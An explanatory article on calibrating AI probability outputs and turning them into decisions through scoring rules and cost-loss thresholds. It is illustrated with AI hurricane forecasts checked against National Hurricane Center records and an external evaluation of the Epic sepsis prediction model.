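# Using probabilistic AI outputs in decisions: calibration and human oversight

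## What calibrated probabilities are and how they guide decisions

Many AI systems give their output as a probability, such as a 70% chance that a storm reaches a stretch of coast, a 4% chance that a scan shows cancer, or 95% confidence in an answer. Somebody then has to use that number to make a decision, usually a yes-or-no one, such as whether to evacuate a town or perform a biopsy. This takes two sets of tools. The first, which draws heavily on weather forecasting, is used to check whether the probabilities can be trusted. The second comes from decision theory and is used to find the probability above which acting has a better outcome, on average, than not acting.

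A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the cases to which it gives 70%, about 70% turn out true. Gopalan and Hu (2025) define this using averages in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. If an event counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the average outcome among all cases given a probability v must equal v, for every v the system outputs. A single forecast cannot show whether a system is calibrated. As Lane (2025) notes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, a forecast of 0.7 misses by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it does not, yet ten such forecasts are perfectly calibrated if seven of them come true.

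### Calibrated with respect to which groups?

Two forecasters can give 60% and 30% for the same day and both be perfectly calibrated, because calibration concerns only the average within a group of days and each forecaster groups the days differently. A claim of calibration is therefore incomplete unless the grouping is specified. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines a predictor as calibrated with respect to a grouping if the probability it gives each case equals the frequency in that case's group. If everyone is in one group, the predictor gives everyone the overall frequency, or base rate. If every distinct combination of features is its own group, the predictor has to match the true probability given everything the system can observe. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models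 to support medical decisions*, consider that standard unachievable in practice. People usually use "calibrated" to mean something between these extremes, with cases grouped by stated confidence.

A model can meet that middle standard and still give the wrong risk for particular groups. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of some disease, and 200 of them turn out to have it. The model is calibrated at 20%. But suppose 100 of the patients had an earlier illness, and 60 of these have the disease, compared with 140 of the other 900. The risk was then 60% in the small group and about 16% in the large one, and a doctor who knows a patient's history would be wrong to use 20% as that patient's risk.

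The same gap can make predictions unfair. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, imagine a lender whose algorithm gives every member of a disadvantaged community that community's average chance of repaying. This number is calibrated for the community as a whole, but it hurts the members who would have repaid. Their remedy, multicalibration, requires calibration within every subgroup, including overlapping ones, that a chosen class of computations can identify from the data. They don't require it for every conceivable subgroup, because that would amount to requiring perfect predictions from a small sample.

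A difference between groups also doesn't always show a fault. In another of their examples, an algorithm forecasts the weather for ten days a year ahead, giving one city an 80% chance of rain each day and another city 20%. It then rains on eight of those days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's sunny days had a much higher forecast chance of rain than the second city's, and its mayor could complain about this, but nobody could have told beforehand which days would be sunny.

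Calibration also depends on the population and the period. ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, is based on data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. Among 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, Van Calster and colleagues found 23% more malignant tumours than the model's probabilities added up to. One would expect such a gap from distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and those it is used on.

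When a system chooses among several answers, most calibration tests measure only how often its most probable answer is right. A system can pass these tests even if its smaller probabilities are badly wrong. Lane warns that this matters for safety when the right action depends on an unlikely but severe outcome. For example, a doctor may care less about whether a 70% probability of a harmless cyst is accurate than about whether a 5% probability of cancer is.

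### Calibration and discrimination

A calibrated forecast can still be useless. Suppose three forecasters predict rain for 1,000 days in a place where it rains on 30% of them. The first always says 30%. The second says 10% on 750 days, 75 of which turn out rainy, and 90% on the other 250, 225 of which do. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps anyone choose a day for a picnic. They differ in discrimination, which is how well a system gives higher probabilities to cases that turn out true than to cases that do not. The third sorts the days exactly as the second does but exaggerates, saying 1% instead of 10% and 99% instead of 90%.

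| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Average gap from the observed frequency | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% every day | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Second | 10% on 750 days, 90% on 250 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Third | 1% on the same 750 days, 99% on the same 250 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.098 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn case with the event has a higher predicted probability than a randomly drawn case without it, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so the second and third forecasters have the same AUROC. ADNEX reached 0.91 on the 894 women. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave that figure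 unchanged, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then appear safe.

The Brier score takes in both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, 0 or 1, and lower is better. The first forecaster misses by 0.7 on 300 days and by 0.3 on 700, and the squares average 0.21. The second misses by 0.1 on 900 days and by 0.9 on the remaining 100, which gives 0.09. Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950, and in 1973 Allan Murphy divided it into parts, a history that *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) recounts. In current terms:

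Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

The uncertainty term is the score of someone who always states the base rate, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The second forecaster has no miscalibration and a discrimination term of 0.12, so their score is 0 − 0.12 + 0.21 = 0.09. The third has the same discrimination and a miscalibration of 0.0081, the square of 0.09. Because uncertainty depends on the base rate, Brier scores are comparable only on the same cases. If an event happens on 1% of days, a forecaster who says 1% every day scores 0.0099 without showing any skill.

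Measuring miscalibration and discrimination separately guards against a common mistake. Researchers often recalibrate a finished model, adjusting its probabilities to bring them closer to the observed frequencies, and then judge the result by calibration error alone. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined one method that had come out best in such a comparison, using seven classifiers that sort images into ten classes. The method cut the miscalibration term to a seventh of its former size, but it lost so much discrimination that the Brier score more than doubled and accuracy fell from 95% to 89%. On a harder set with 100 classes, accuracy fell from about 78% to 48%. A different adjustment removed less of the miscalibration but kept the discrimination, and it gave the best overall scores.

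### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

Analysts use a reliability diagram to show calibration. They sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and for each bin plot how often the event happened against the average probability stated. Points on the diagonal indicate calibrated forecasts. Points below it mean the event happened less often than stated, and points above it mean it happened more often. For ADNEX, nearly the whole curve lay above the diagonal. An overconfident forecaster like the third one produces a line that is too flat, above the diagonal at the low end and below it at the high end.

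The shape of a reliability diagram depends on how the forecasts are binned. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven equal bins, and got three very different diagrams. This is partly because the sample covers only one summer, which leaves some bins nearly empty. Their own method uses an algorithm to choose the bins, assuming only that the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises. It also draws bands that show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster might stray from the diagonal by chance.

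Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number, the gap between stated probability and observed frequency averaged over all cases. It is the most popular measure, but a small change in the predictions can change it greatly. Gopalan and Hu show this with an artificial example in which half the cases never happen and half always do. A predictor that gives 50% to every case is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. If it instead gives 49% to the cases that never happen and 51% to those that always do, its predictions are slightly better, but its ECE rises to 0.49. Binning doesn't reliably fix this, because the result depends on the number of bins. With an even number of equal-width bins, a boundary at 50% separates the two values and the large error remains, while with an odd number both values fall in the middle bin and the error disappears.

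Real systems show a milder form of the problem. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, differed by up to about 13% in relative terms depending on whether ten or twenty bins were used, because the model's stated confidence clusters on a few values such as 90, 95 and 100. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate the unbinned error from a finite sample without further assumptions. An ECE quoted without the number of cases and the binning is therefore hard to interpret. Van Calster and colleagues prefer the diagram, with confidence intervals, because a model can overstate risk in one range and understate it in another, which a single number does not show.

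### Why honest probabilities score best

Unlike ECE, the Brier score also gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70% and reports a probability r. The expected score is 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r², which simplifies to 0.21 + (r − 0.7)². This is lowest, at 0.21, when r is 0.7. Rounding the report up to 100% raises the expected score to 0.30.

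A score that uses the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance of happening and the forecaster reports a probability r, the expected score is 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, or 0.7 − 0.4r. Reporting 70% gives 0.42, while reporting 100% gives 0.30, which is better because lower scores are better. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper. So is the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It grows without limit as a forecaster comes closer to ruling out something that then occurs. Accuracy with a cut-off at one half is proper but not strictly proper, since it treats 51% and 99% as the same forecast.

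Developers train and choose AI models by their scores, so a score that favours exaggeration will lead them to models that exaggerate. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX for the newer patients, every strictly proper measure improved, but most of the usual summaries of right and wrong classifications, including accuracy, got worse. Anyone judging by accuracy alone would have rejected the better probabilities.

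### From a probability to an action

Suppose there are two options, to act or not to act, and two possible errors. Acting when the event does not happen is a false positive and costs C_FP. Failing to act when it does happen is a false negative and costs C_FN. Measure both against the right action in the same situation, and let p be the probability of the event. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting one of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

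p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The decision threshold is the harm of a needless action divided by the combined harm of a needless action and a missed event. If a missed event is nine times as bad as a needless action, the threshold is 1/10, and one should act on any probability above 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Only the ratio matters, so neither error needs a monetary value. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version, which goes back to work by Charles Elkan in 2001 and uses the values of all four combinations of action and outcome.

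Doctors use such a threshold with ADNEX. A common recommendation is to perform advanced surgery instead of a conservative operation when the chance of malignancy is 10% or more. This means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each one that a malignant tumour required. Of the 894 women, the model put 578 at or above the threshold, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 a benign one. It put 316 below, of whom 20 had a malignant tumour. If a needless advanced operation counts as 1 and a malignant tumour treated conservatively counts as 9, the errors add up to 164 + 180 = 344. The total would have been 460 if every woman had received advanced surgery, one for each benign tumour, and 3,906 if none had. The threshold led to far fewer than nine needless operations for each necessary one, because that ratio describes a patient exactly at the threshold, and most patients above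 it were well above it.

The threshold depends on the consequences, so it should be set for each decision and reflect what matters to the people who bear the results. Van Calster and colleagues discuss thresholds that clinicians in different countries would accept, ranging from 5%, or nineteen needless operations per necessary one, to 40%, or three for every two. A patient with a 20% risk would have advanced surgery at the lowest threshold but not at the highest, even if everyone agreed about the risk. This is the main argument for having a system output a probability rather than a bare yes or no, which has a weighting of the possible harms built in that often nobody chose.

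Calibration makes this division of labour possible. Gopalan and Hu prove that, if a predictor is perfectly calibrated, a person who knows only its prediction can do no better than treat that prediction as the true probability, whatever the decision and the possible losses. They also prove that only a calibrated predictor has this property for every decision. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) describes the guarantee as "no surprises", meaning that people's losses are on average what they expected, and "no regrets", meaning that no other way of using the same prediction would have served them better.

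A calibrated probability can still be uninformative. If each error counts as a loss of 1, a user of the first rain forecaster never prepares for rain and loses 0.3 a day on average. A user of the second prepares on the 90% days and loses 0.1. Two calibrated forecasters can also have the same discrimination term in the Brier score and differ in how useful they are to a given user. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) constructs such a pair. One gives 50% on two thirds of occasions and 0% or 100%, equally often, on the rest. The other always gives about 21% or about 79%. Someone with a threshold of 25% does better with the first, and someone with a threshold of 50% does better with the second.

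### What an overconfident number costs

The third rain forecaster's Brier score of 0.098 looks nearly as good as the second's 0.09, but the third's forecasts can lead to much worse decisions. Suppose a needless precaution causes a loss of 1 and an unprotected rainy day a loss of 19, so that the precaution is worth taking when the chance of rain is above 5%. Users of the first two forecasters see at least 10% every day, so they always take the precaution, and their average loss is 0.7 a day. Users of the third see 1% on 750 days and do nothing. It rains on 75 of those days, which raises their average loss to 1.45 a day, more than twice as much. For this decision, the third forecaster is less useful than the first, who gives the same probability every day, because the third has real skill but overstates it.

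Perez-Lebel and colleagues give a general formula for the loss from miscalibration. If the stated probability and the true frequency fall on the same side of the threshold, miscalibration causes no loss because the action is the same. If they fall on opposite sides, the expected loss per case is (C_FP + C_FN) times the distance between the true frequency and the threshold. On the 750 days, that is 20 × (0.10 − 0.05), or 1 per day.

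So the same calibration error can harm one user's decisions without affecting another's. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a predictor that says 40% when the true frequency is 20% and 60% when it is 80%. Its ECE is 0.2, yet a person who acts only above a threshold of 50% makes the same decisions they would make with the true frequencies. With a threshold of 30%, the same person acts on every 40% forecast, even though the true frequency of 20% is too low to justify acting.

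*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examines software that either acts on a request by itself or sends it to a person for review. The study sets the loss from a review at 1 and from a wrong automatic action at 10, so the software should act alone only when its confidence exceeds 90%. On Portuguese requests, one well-calibrated model had a loss of 0.248 per item at this threshold, close to the 0.234 achieved with a threshold fitted to past data. A miscalibrated model had a loss of 0.99, barely better than reviewing everything. Recalibration reduced it to 0.79.

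If the observed frequency rises steadily with the stated probability, moving the threshold works as well as correcting the probabilities. For example, if events given a 1% probability happen 10% of the time, a user who wants to act at a 10% risk can act when the model gives 1%. Either way, someone must first collect enough outcomes to learn how often the events happen at each stated probability. Neither fix separates people who are given the same probability but have different risks. If a calibrated 8% covers some patients at 2% and others at 14%, a doctor with a 10% threshold will leave the patients at 14% untreated, and only a better model or more information about the patients can help.

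### Dividing the work between people and machines

A person often has information that the system lacks. A doctor may have known the patient for years, while the system has only the image. Nalisnick and colleagues distinguish three basic ways of combining the two.

In the most common arrangement, assistance, a person decides after seeing the AI's output, as when a radiologist consults a program's reading of a scan. The person uses their own judgment to set the threshold for acting and to decide how much weight to give the AI's probability.

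In combination, a person and a model both judge the case, and a fixed rule merges their judgments. Astronomers have identified supernovae by merging volunteers' classifications with a neural network's. Suppose a model gives 80% for yes, which is odds of 4 to 1, and a person who is right 80% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, also says yes. Bayes' rule multiplies the model's odds by the person's 4 to 1, giving 16 to 1, or about 94%. This is correct only if, for a given true answer, the person's errors are independent of the model's. If both relied on the same clues in a picture, the rule counts that evidence twice and 94% is too high. Nalisnick and colleagues found this problem with real human classifications of photographs, where the best-calibrated version of the model never gave the best combined prediction.

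In delegation, each case goes to either the machine or a person, and whichever receives it decides alone. Online platforms do this when software removes plainly prohibited posts and sends the doubtful ones to moderators. Passing a case from the machine to a person is called deferral, and the share of cases the machine decides is called coverage. A good delegation rule must depend on how likely the person is to be right as well as how confident the machine is.

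In all three, people can misjudge the AI as well as the case. Overreliance is giving AI output more weight than its reliability warrants, and underreliance is giving it less. Both depend on the system and on what the person knows, so neither can be identified just by counting how often people agree with the AI. Following every suggestion may be sensible for a novice using an excellent system but reckless for an expert using a poor one. Automation bias is the narrower tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite having other evidence against it. A nurse who can see that a patient is recovering but starts treatment because the risk score is high shows automation bias. A nurse who has only the score to go on does not show it, even if the score is wrong.

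## Hurricane forecasts from AI models

Few fields suit calibrated probabilities better than weather forecasting, because new forecasts come several times a day, outcomes are public within days, and meteorologists have scored their forecasts for decades. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) predicts the position and strength of tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and weaker tropical storms, in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. It issues a forecast every six hours for up to five days ahead, and after the season it checks each one against a reconstruction of the storm. It publishes the errors of individual forecasts back to 1970.

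NHC forecasters also state probabilities, giving each area of disturbed weather a chance of becoming a tropical cyclone, in steps of ten percentage points. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) checked 664 of these forecasts for the 2025 Atlantic season. The two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, though storms formed slightly more often than forecast when the stated probability was 70–90%. The seven-day probabilities were too low in the 10–30% range, and in the eastern Pacific they were too low across almost the whole range. The seven-day bias also appears in the last three seasons combined, so quick feedback has not removed it.

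### How an AI model produces many possible futures

Small errors in measuring today's weather grow into large errors within days, so a single forecast doesn't show what else might happen. Meteorologists therefore run many slightly different forecasts, together called an ensemble. The traditional method is to simulate the physics of the atmosphere repeatedly from slightly different starting conditions. The leading traditional system, ENS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), includes 50 such simulations.

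AI weather models learn from past weather how one state of the atmosphere follows another. Many early models learned by minimising the average squared error, which pushes a model towards the average of all possible futures. If a hurricane might be in either of two places, the average shows a weak storm spread across both. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) presents a Google DeepMind model that produces distinct futures. GenCast starts with random noise and uses the current global weather and the weather 12 hours earlier to refine it, in repeated passes, into a plausible weather map for 12 hours ahead. It then uses that map as input for the next step, and 30 steps make a 15-day forecast. Repeating the process with new random noise produces a different forecast.

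DeepMind's next model, FGN, is faster and more accurate. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes two sources of variety in its forecasts. The differences between four separately trained networks represent uncertainty about the model itself. Within each network, 32 random numbers alter the calculation at every six-hour step to represent the weather's unpredictability given the available data. The network produces the next map in a single pass. Generating one possible 15-day future takes 60 steps and just under a minute on one of Google's AI chips.

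The same 32 random numbers affect the whole map, so its 87 million values vary together. If each place had its own random numbers, the odds could be right at every place while the map as a whole was a jumble with no recognisable storm. The physics-based systems are still needed because both AI models take their starting conditions from them.

In August 2026 DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on a version of FGN built for cyclones. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the developers trained it on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms to predict a storm's track, strength and wind field directly. It produced 50 possible scenarios at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026.

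The probability of an event in an ensemble is the share of futures in which it happens. If 150 of 1,000 futures put the storm's centre in a given area at a given time, the chance is 15%. If 40 of them bring hurricane-force winds to a town, the chance of those winds there is 4%. The larger ensemble helps most with unlikely outcomes. An outcome with a 1% chance under the model will be missing from all of 50 futures about 60% of the time, but almost never from all of 1,000. Adding futures does not correct the model's probabilities if they are wrong.

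### Testing an ensemble

If an ensemble is calibrated, the real weather should look like one more future drawn from the same set. The futures should then lie about as far from their own average as that average lies from what actually happens. Apart from a small correction for the number of futures, the check is

spread–error ratio = √(average variance of the futures) / √(average squared error of their mean)

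The ideal ratio is 1. If the futures typically lie 60 km from their average position and the average misses the storm by 120 km, the ratio is 0.5 and the ensemble is overconfident. A ratio above 1 suggests too much spread. Price and colleagues found ratios close to 1 for GenCast, whereas an ensemble made by varying the starting conditions of an older DeepMind model, GraphCast, was consistently overconfident. FGN's ratio stayed very close to 1 however far ahead it was forecasting.

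The ratio has the same weakness as any test of calibration alone. An ensemble made of randomly chosen weather from past years would also score about 1 and would say nothing about this week's storm. Being too wide for some storms and too narrow for others can average out to 1 as well. Forecasters therefore also use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which rewards both calibration and sharpness:

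CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here y is the outcome, say a wind speed, and F(z) is the forecast probability that the wind will be z or less. The term 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. For each speed z, the squared term is the Brier score of the forecast that the wind will not exceed z, and the integral adds these scores up over all speeds. For an ensemble, the result equals the average distance between the futures and the outcome, minus half the average distance between the futures (including each one's zero distance from itself).

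Suppose the wind reaches 110 knots. If an ensemble has two futures, at 100 and 120 knots, its average error is 10 and its spread term is 5, so its CRPS is 10 − 5 = 5. If both futures are at 100, there is no spread to subtract and the score is 10. If the futures are at 80 and 140, the score is 30 − 15 = 15. Lower scores are better, so the CRPS penalises both overconfidence and unnecessary spread. The CRPS is strictly proper, and FGN's training directly minimises a version of it, using two generated futures for each training example.

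By this score, GenCast did significantly better than ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time in 2019. It was the first AI model to beat the leading physics-based ensemble at comparable resolution. FGN then beat GenCast on 99.9% of combinations in 2023, by 6.5% on average, and its storm tracks three days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's two days ahead. Google DeepMind reports that the cyclone model in the *Nature* paper gained more than a day of lead time over other leading models in forecasting the track, strength and wind field of storms from 2023 and 2024.

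### The 2025 and 2026 seasons

Those tests used past weather. The harder test began in 2025, when the NHC first used AI models in its live forecasting. The table compares the errors that Cangialosi and colleagues report for the NHC's official forecasts and for the average of DeepMind's ensemble on the same cases. Track errors are in nautical miles (1.85 km each), and strength errors are in knots of maximum wind speed.

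| Lead time | Atlantic track: NHC / DeepMind | Atlantic strength: NHC / DeepMind | Eastern Pacific track: NHC / DeepMind | Eastern Pacific strength: NHC / DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 / 26.4 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 2 days | 49.2 / 41.4 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 3 days | 81.4 / 66.5 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 4 days | 113.9 / 111.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
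| 5 days | 168.5 / 173.1 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's track errors were 15–18% smaller than the NHC's at one to three days but slightly larger at five days. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind had no advantage at one day, but its track errors were 22–27% smaller at four and five days. The two forecast storm strength about equally well in the Atlantic, but the NHC did better at every lead time in the eastern Pacific.

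Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that DeepMind's model continued to beat the official track forecast in 2026. Through September 6, its lead across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific was up to 30% at five days. Its strength forecasts were about as good as the NHC's. The best strength forecasts came from HCCA, which combines several models and corrects for their past biases.

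In early October, Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model favoured the western Florida Panhandle from the start. A single storm is weak evidence, but this one matches the pattern over two seasons.

The evaluators are not fully independent of the developer. Cangialosi and Martinez co-authored DeepMind's *Nature* paper, as did James Franklin, the former NHC branch chief who supplied Lowry's 2026 figures. However, the forecasts and storm positions behind such comparisons are on record, so errors would be hard to hide.

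DeepMind's success does not carry over to AI models in general. Lowry notes that ECMWF's AI model forecast tracks well in 2025, but its strength forecasts were worse than a simple estimate from past storms. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* links such errors to training, since a version trained to forecast several steps in a row predicted tracks well but made storms far too weak. ECMWF has since added a second AI system that predicts the first one's errors. In tests on 2025 storms, it cut the error in strength to about a third of its previous size.

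### What forecasters add

NHC forecasters weigh many models against one another, study measurements from aircraft flown into the storm, and decide when to issue watches and warnings. Since 2025 they have also had access to DeepMind's forecasts. The table therefore compares the model alone with people who could consult its forecasts when they arrived in time.

On average error, the forecasters' changes made the track forecasts worse at most lead times and the strength forecasts better or no worse at most lead times. Copying the model would have given more accurate Atlantic track forecasts over the first three days. Nobody could have known that in 2025, because the model had no record in live use, so giving it limited weight was sensible. After a second season of similar results, giving it so little weight looks more like underreliance.

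Forecasters give up some accuracy deliberately. A model's track can swing back and forth with every run, so they wait to see whether a shift lasts before they follow it fully, which makes them slow to respond when the shift is real. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much lower track errors than the NHC, but its track at first shifted far more from one forecast to the next. Cangialosi and colleagues found that over 2023–2025, official forecasts four and five days ahead changed less from one to the next than those of the leading individual models, and also had lower errors.

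In 2023–2025, forecasters also caught more episodes of rapid intensification (a rise in maximum winds of at least 30 knots within 24 hours) than the models in the comparison did. DeepMind's model was not yet in use for the first two of those seasons. The best-known case is Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. The NHC forecast almost three days ahead that it would arrive as a Category 5 storm, the highest category. The NHC's director, quoted in WeatherNation's *Atlantic Hurricane Season Closes Near Normal*, said the center's strength forecasts beat every model at nearly every lead time. Google DeepMind says its model helped the NHC make the Category 5 forecast. Both accounts can be right, in which case the model helped the forecasters and they improved on its output.

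### What a sharper forecast is worth

Suppose protecting a site against a hurricane costs 20,000 and a hit on the unprotected site causes a loss of 100,000. If the chance of a hit is p, the expected loss without protection is p × 100,000, so protecting the site is cheaper when p is above 20%. In general, the threshold is C/L, the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. Meteorologists have used this cost–loss model since the 1950s. The general threshold formula gives the same result. Needless protection wastes 20,000, while failing to protect before a hit costs an extra 80,000 (the 100,000 loss minus the 20,000 saved on protection), so the threshold is 20/(20 + 80), or 20%.

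Suppose 100 storms threaten the site and 10 hit it. A blunt forecast gives a 30% chance of a hit for 20 of the storms, 6 of which hit, and 5% for the other 80, 4 of which hit. A sharper one gives 80% for 10 storms, 8 of which hit, and about 2% for the other 90, 2 of which hit. Both forecasts are calibrated. The owner protects the site whenever the forecast chance is above 20%.

| Basis for the decision | Times protected | Unprotected hits | Total cost |
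|---|---|---|---|
| Always protect | 100 | 0 | 2,000,000 |
| Never protect | 0 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Blunt forecast | 20 | 4 | 800,000 |
| Sharper forecast | 10 | 2 | 400,000 |
| Perfect forecast | 10 | 0 | 200,000 |

The sharper forecast saves this owner 400,000 more than the blunt one. Half of that comes from protecting the site ten fewer times and half from two fewer unprotected hits. Forecasters measure such gains by relative economic value, which is the amount a forecast saves over the best policy without one, divided by the amount a perfect forecast would save. Without a forecast, this owner would never protect the site. Compared with that policy, a perfect forecast would save 800,000, so the blunt forecast, which saves 200,000, has a value of 25%, and the sharper one, which saves 600,000, has a value of 75%.

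Another owner may gain nothing from the choice of forecast. If protection costs only 2,000, the threshold is 2% and both forecasts are always above it, so this owner protects the site every time and pays 200,000 in total with either one.

Price and colleagues compared the economic value of GenCast and ENS forecasts of where cyclones would be. For a user whose possible loss is 100 times the cost of protection, GenCast's relative economic value was 11% higher than that of ENS one day ahead, 38% higher at three days and 106% higher at five. Alet and colleagues found a further gain with FGN, especially for users with low probability thresholds and at longer lead times. Many decisions about cyclones have to be made at these longer lead times because an evacuation or a shutdown can take days.

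The cost–loss model treats protection as a single choice, but an owner gets a new forecast every six hours. If the stated chance goes from 25% to 15% and back, someone following the rule strictly would start boarding up, stop, and start again, paying for some of the work twice. Steady forecasts avoid some of that cost, a benefit that average track error doesn't measure.

### Limits of the evidence

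The five-day Atlantic comparison for 2025 uses 59 forecasts from at most 11 storms. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm often miss in the same direction, so they are not independent tests, and the small difference between DeepMind and the NHC at five days is not informative. The larger gains at one to three days are better evidence, particularly because DeepMind also did well in a second season. However, that season had only 10 named Atlantic storms and one Atlantic hurricane, according to *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026), and most of the year's hurricanes were in the Pacific.

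The shortage of cases is worst for rare extremes, where the possible losses are greatest. Even 1,000 independent cases would give only a rough check on a stated 1% chance, since anything from about 4 to 16 occurrences would be consistent with a true rate of 1%. An ensemble of 1,000 simulated futures can put the chance of a catastrophic landfall at 0.3%, but no hurricane record is long enough to confirm that figure. The comparisons with the NHC don't test it either, because they use only the ensemble's average and leave out its spread.

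Most people see the NHC's forecast cone rather than these probabilities. The cone shows where the storm's centre will probably go. For each lead time, the NHC draws a circle just large enough to have contained two-thirds of its forecast errors over the previous five years, and the cone encloses these circles. In the Atlantic in 2026, the radius is 39 nautical miles at one day and 200 at five. The centre ends up outside the circle for a given lead time about a third of the time, and damaging wind and flooding can reach far beyond the centre, so people can be in danger outside the cone, though it is easy to mistake it for the whole danger area. The cone widens because forecast errors grow with lead time, but it can look as though the storm is expected to grow.

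The cone's circles are also the same size for every storm in a basin. In 2025 the NHC's track errors were generally low for Melissa and much larger for Imelda and Fernand, so a cone that is right on average can be too wide for one storm and too narrow for another. An ensemble's spread can vary from storm to storm. The site owner with the 20% threshold can also use the ensemble to estimate the chance of damaging winds at that site, which the cone doesn't show.

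## A hospital sepsis alert: poor performance and too many alarms

Forecasters can compare a hurricane forecast with the storm's recorded track within days. Predictions of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, are harder to check, because doctors define sepsis in several ways and often start treatment before they can be sure a patient has it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to 4% higher mortality.

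In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading US supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn hospitals of sepsis earlier. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had tested it properly.

### How a score becomes an alert

The first version is a logistic regression. It weights each item of data in a patient's record, adds the weighted items and converts the total to a score from 0 to 100. The data include demographic details, laboratory results, radiology and medication. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes.

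Karandeep Singh, who helped test the model, explains in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score represents the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Many hospitals set the alert to trigger at a score of 5 or 6. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied two emergency departments in Houston where a pop-up interrupted any doctor or nurse who opened the chart of a patient scoring at least 6. If the score were a calibrated probability, a threshold of 6 would suit a hospital that considers a missed case about 16 times as bad as a needless alert.

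### What outside researchers found

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes the best-known test, published in 2021. Researchers compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes for 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76–0.83. With the alert threshold set at 6, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) yet flagged 18% of all stays. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics.

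Much of the gap between the two AUROC figures arose because the evaluations defined success differently. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by a clinician's intervention, such as an order for antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by recognising patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis, especially because antibiotics were among its inputs. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and gave the model no credit for late alerts.

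The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a stricter test, in which the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. Its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

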